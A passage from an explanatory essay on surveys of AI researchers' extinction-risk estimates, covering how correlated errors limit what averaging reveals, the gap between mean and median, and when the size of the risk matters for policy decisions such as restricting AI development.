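The outsider can also treat the answers as estimates and average them. In 2023 the mean was 16.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the respondents' errors were independent and had no common bias, the mean would typically be within about 0.6 points of the right figure. But as with the language models, the spread leaves out any error they all share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the shared part is typically

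23 × √(0.2/0.8) = 11.5 points

The right figure could then easily be 5 percent or 28 percent, and surveying every AI researcher in the world would barely narrow that range. The choice of average also matters. In 2024 the mean was about 18 percent and the median was 10 percent, a gap many times larger than the sampling error.

For some decisions, the exact size of the risk hardly matters. Another reader of Hanania's essay argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar responses, because in either case people should try to make the risk many times smaller. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the problem to defence planning, where planners prepare for an attack that is plausible and would be disastrous without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also notes that a government can learn little from a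 20 percent forecast alone about whether a given policy would change that figure.

The size of the risk does matter when a precaution has serious drawbacks. Suppose a government could halve the risk by restricting AI development, and its citizens would accept this only if it removed at least three percentage points of risk. The restriction would fail this test at a risk of 5 percent, the researchers' median estimate in 2023, and pass it at 10 percent, their median a year later. A shift of four or five respondents in every hundred would have been enough to change the policy.
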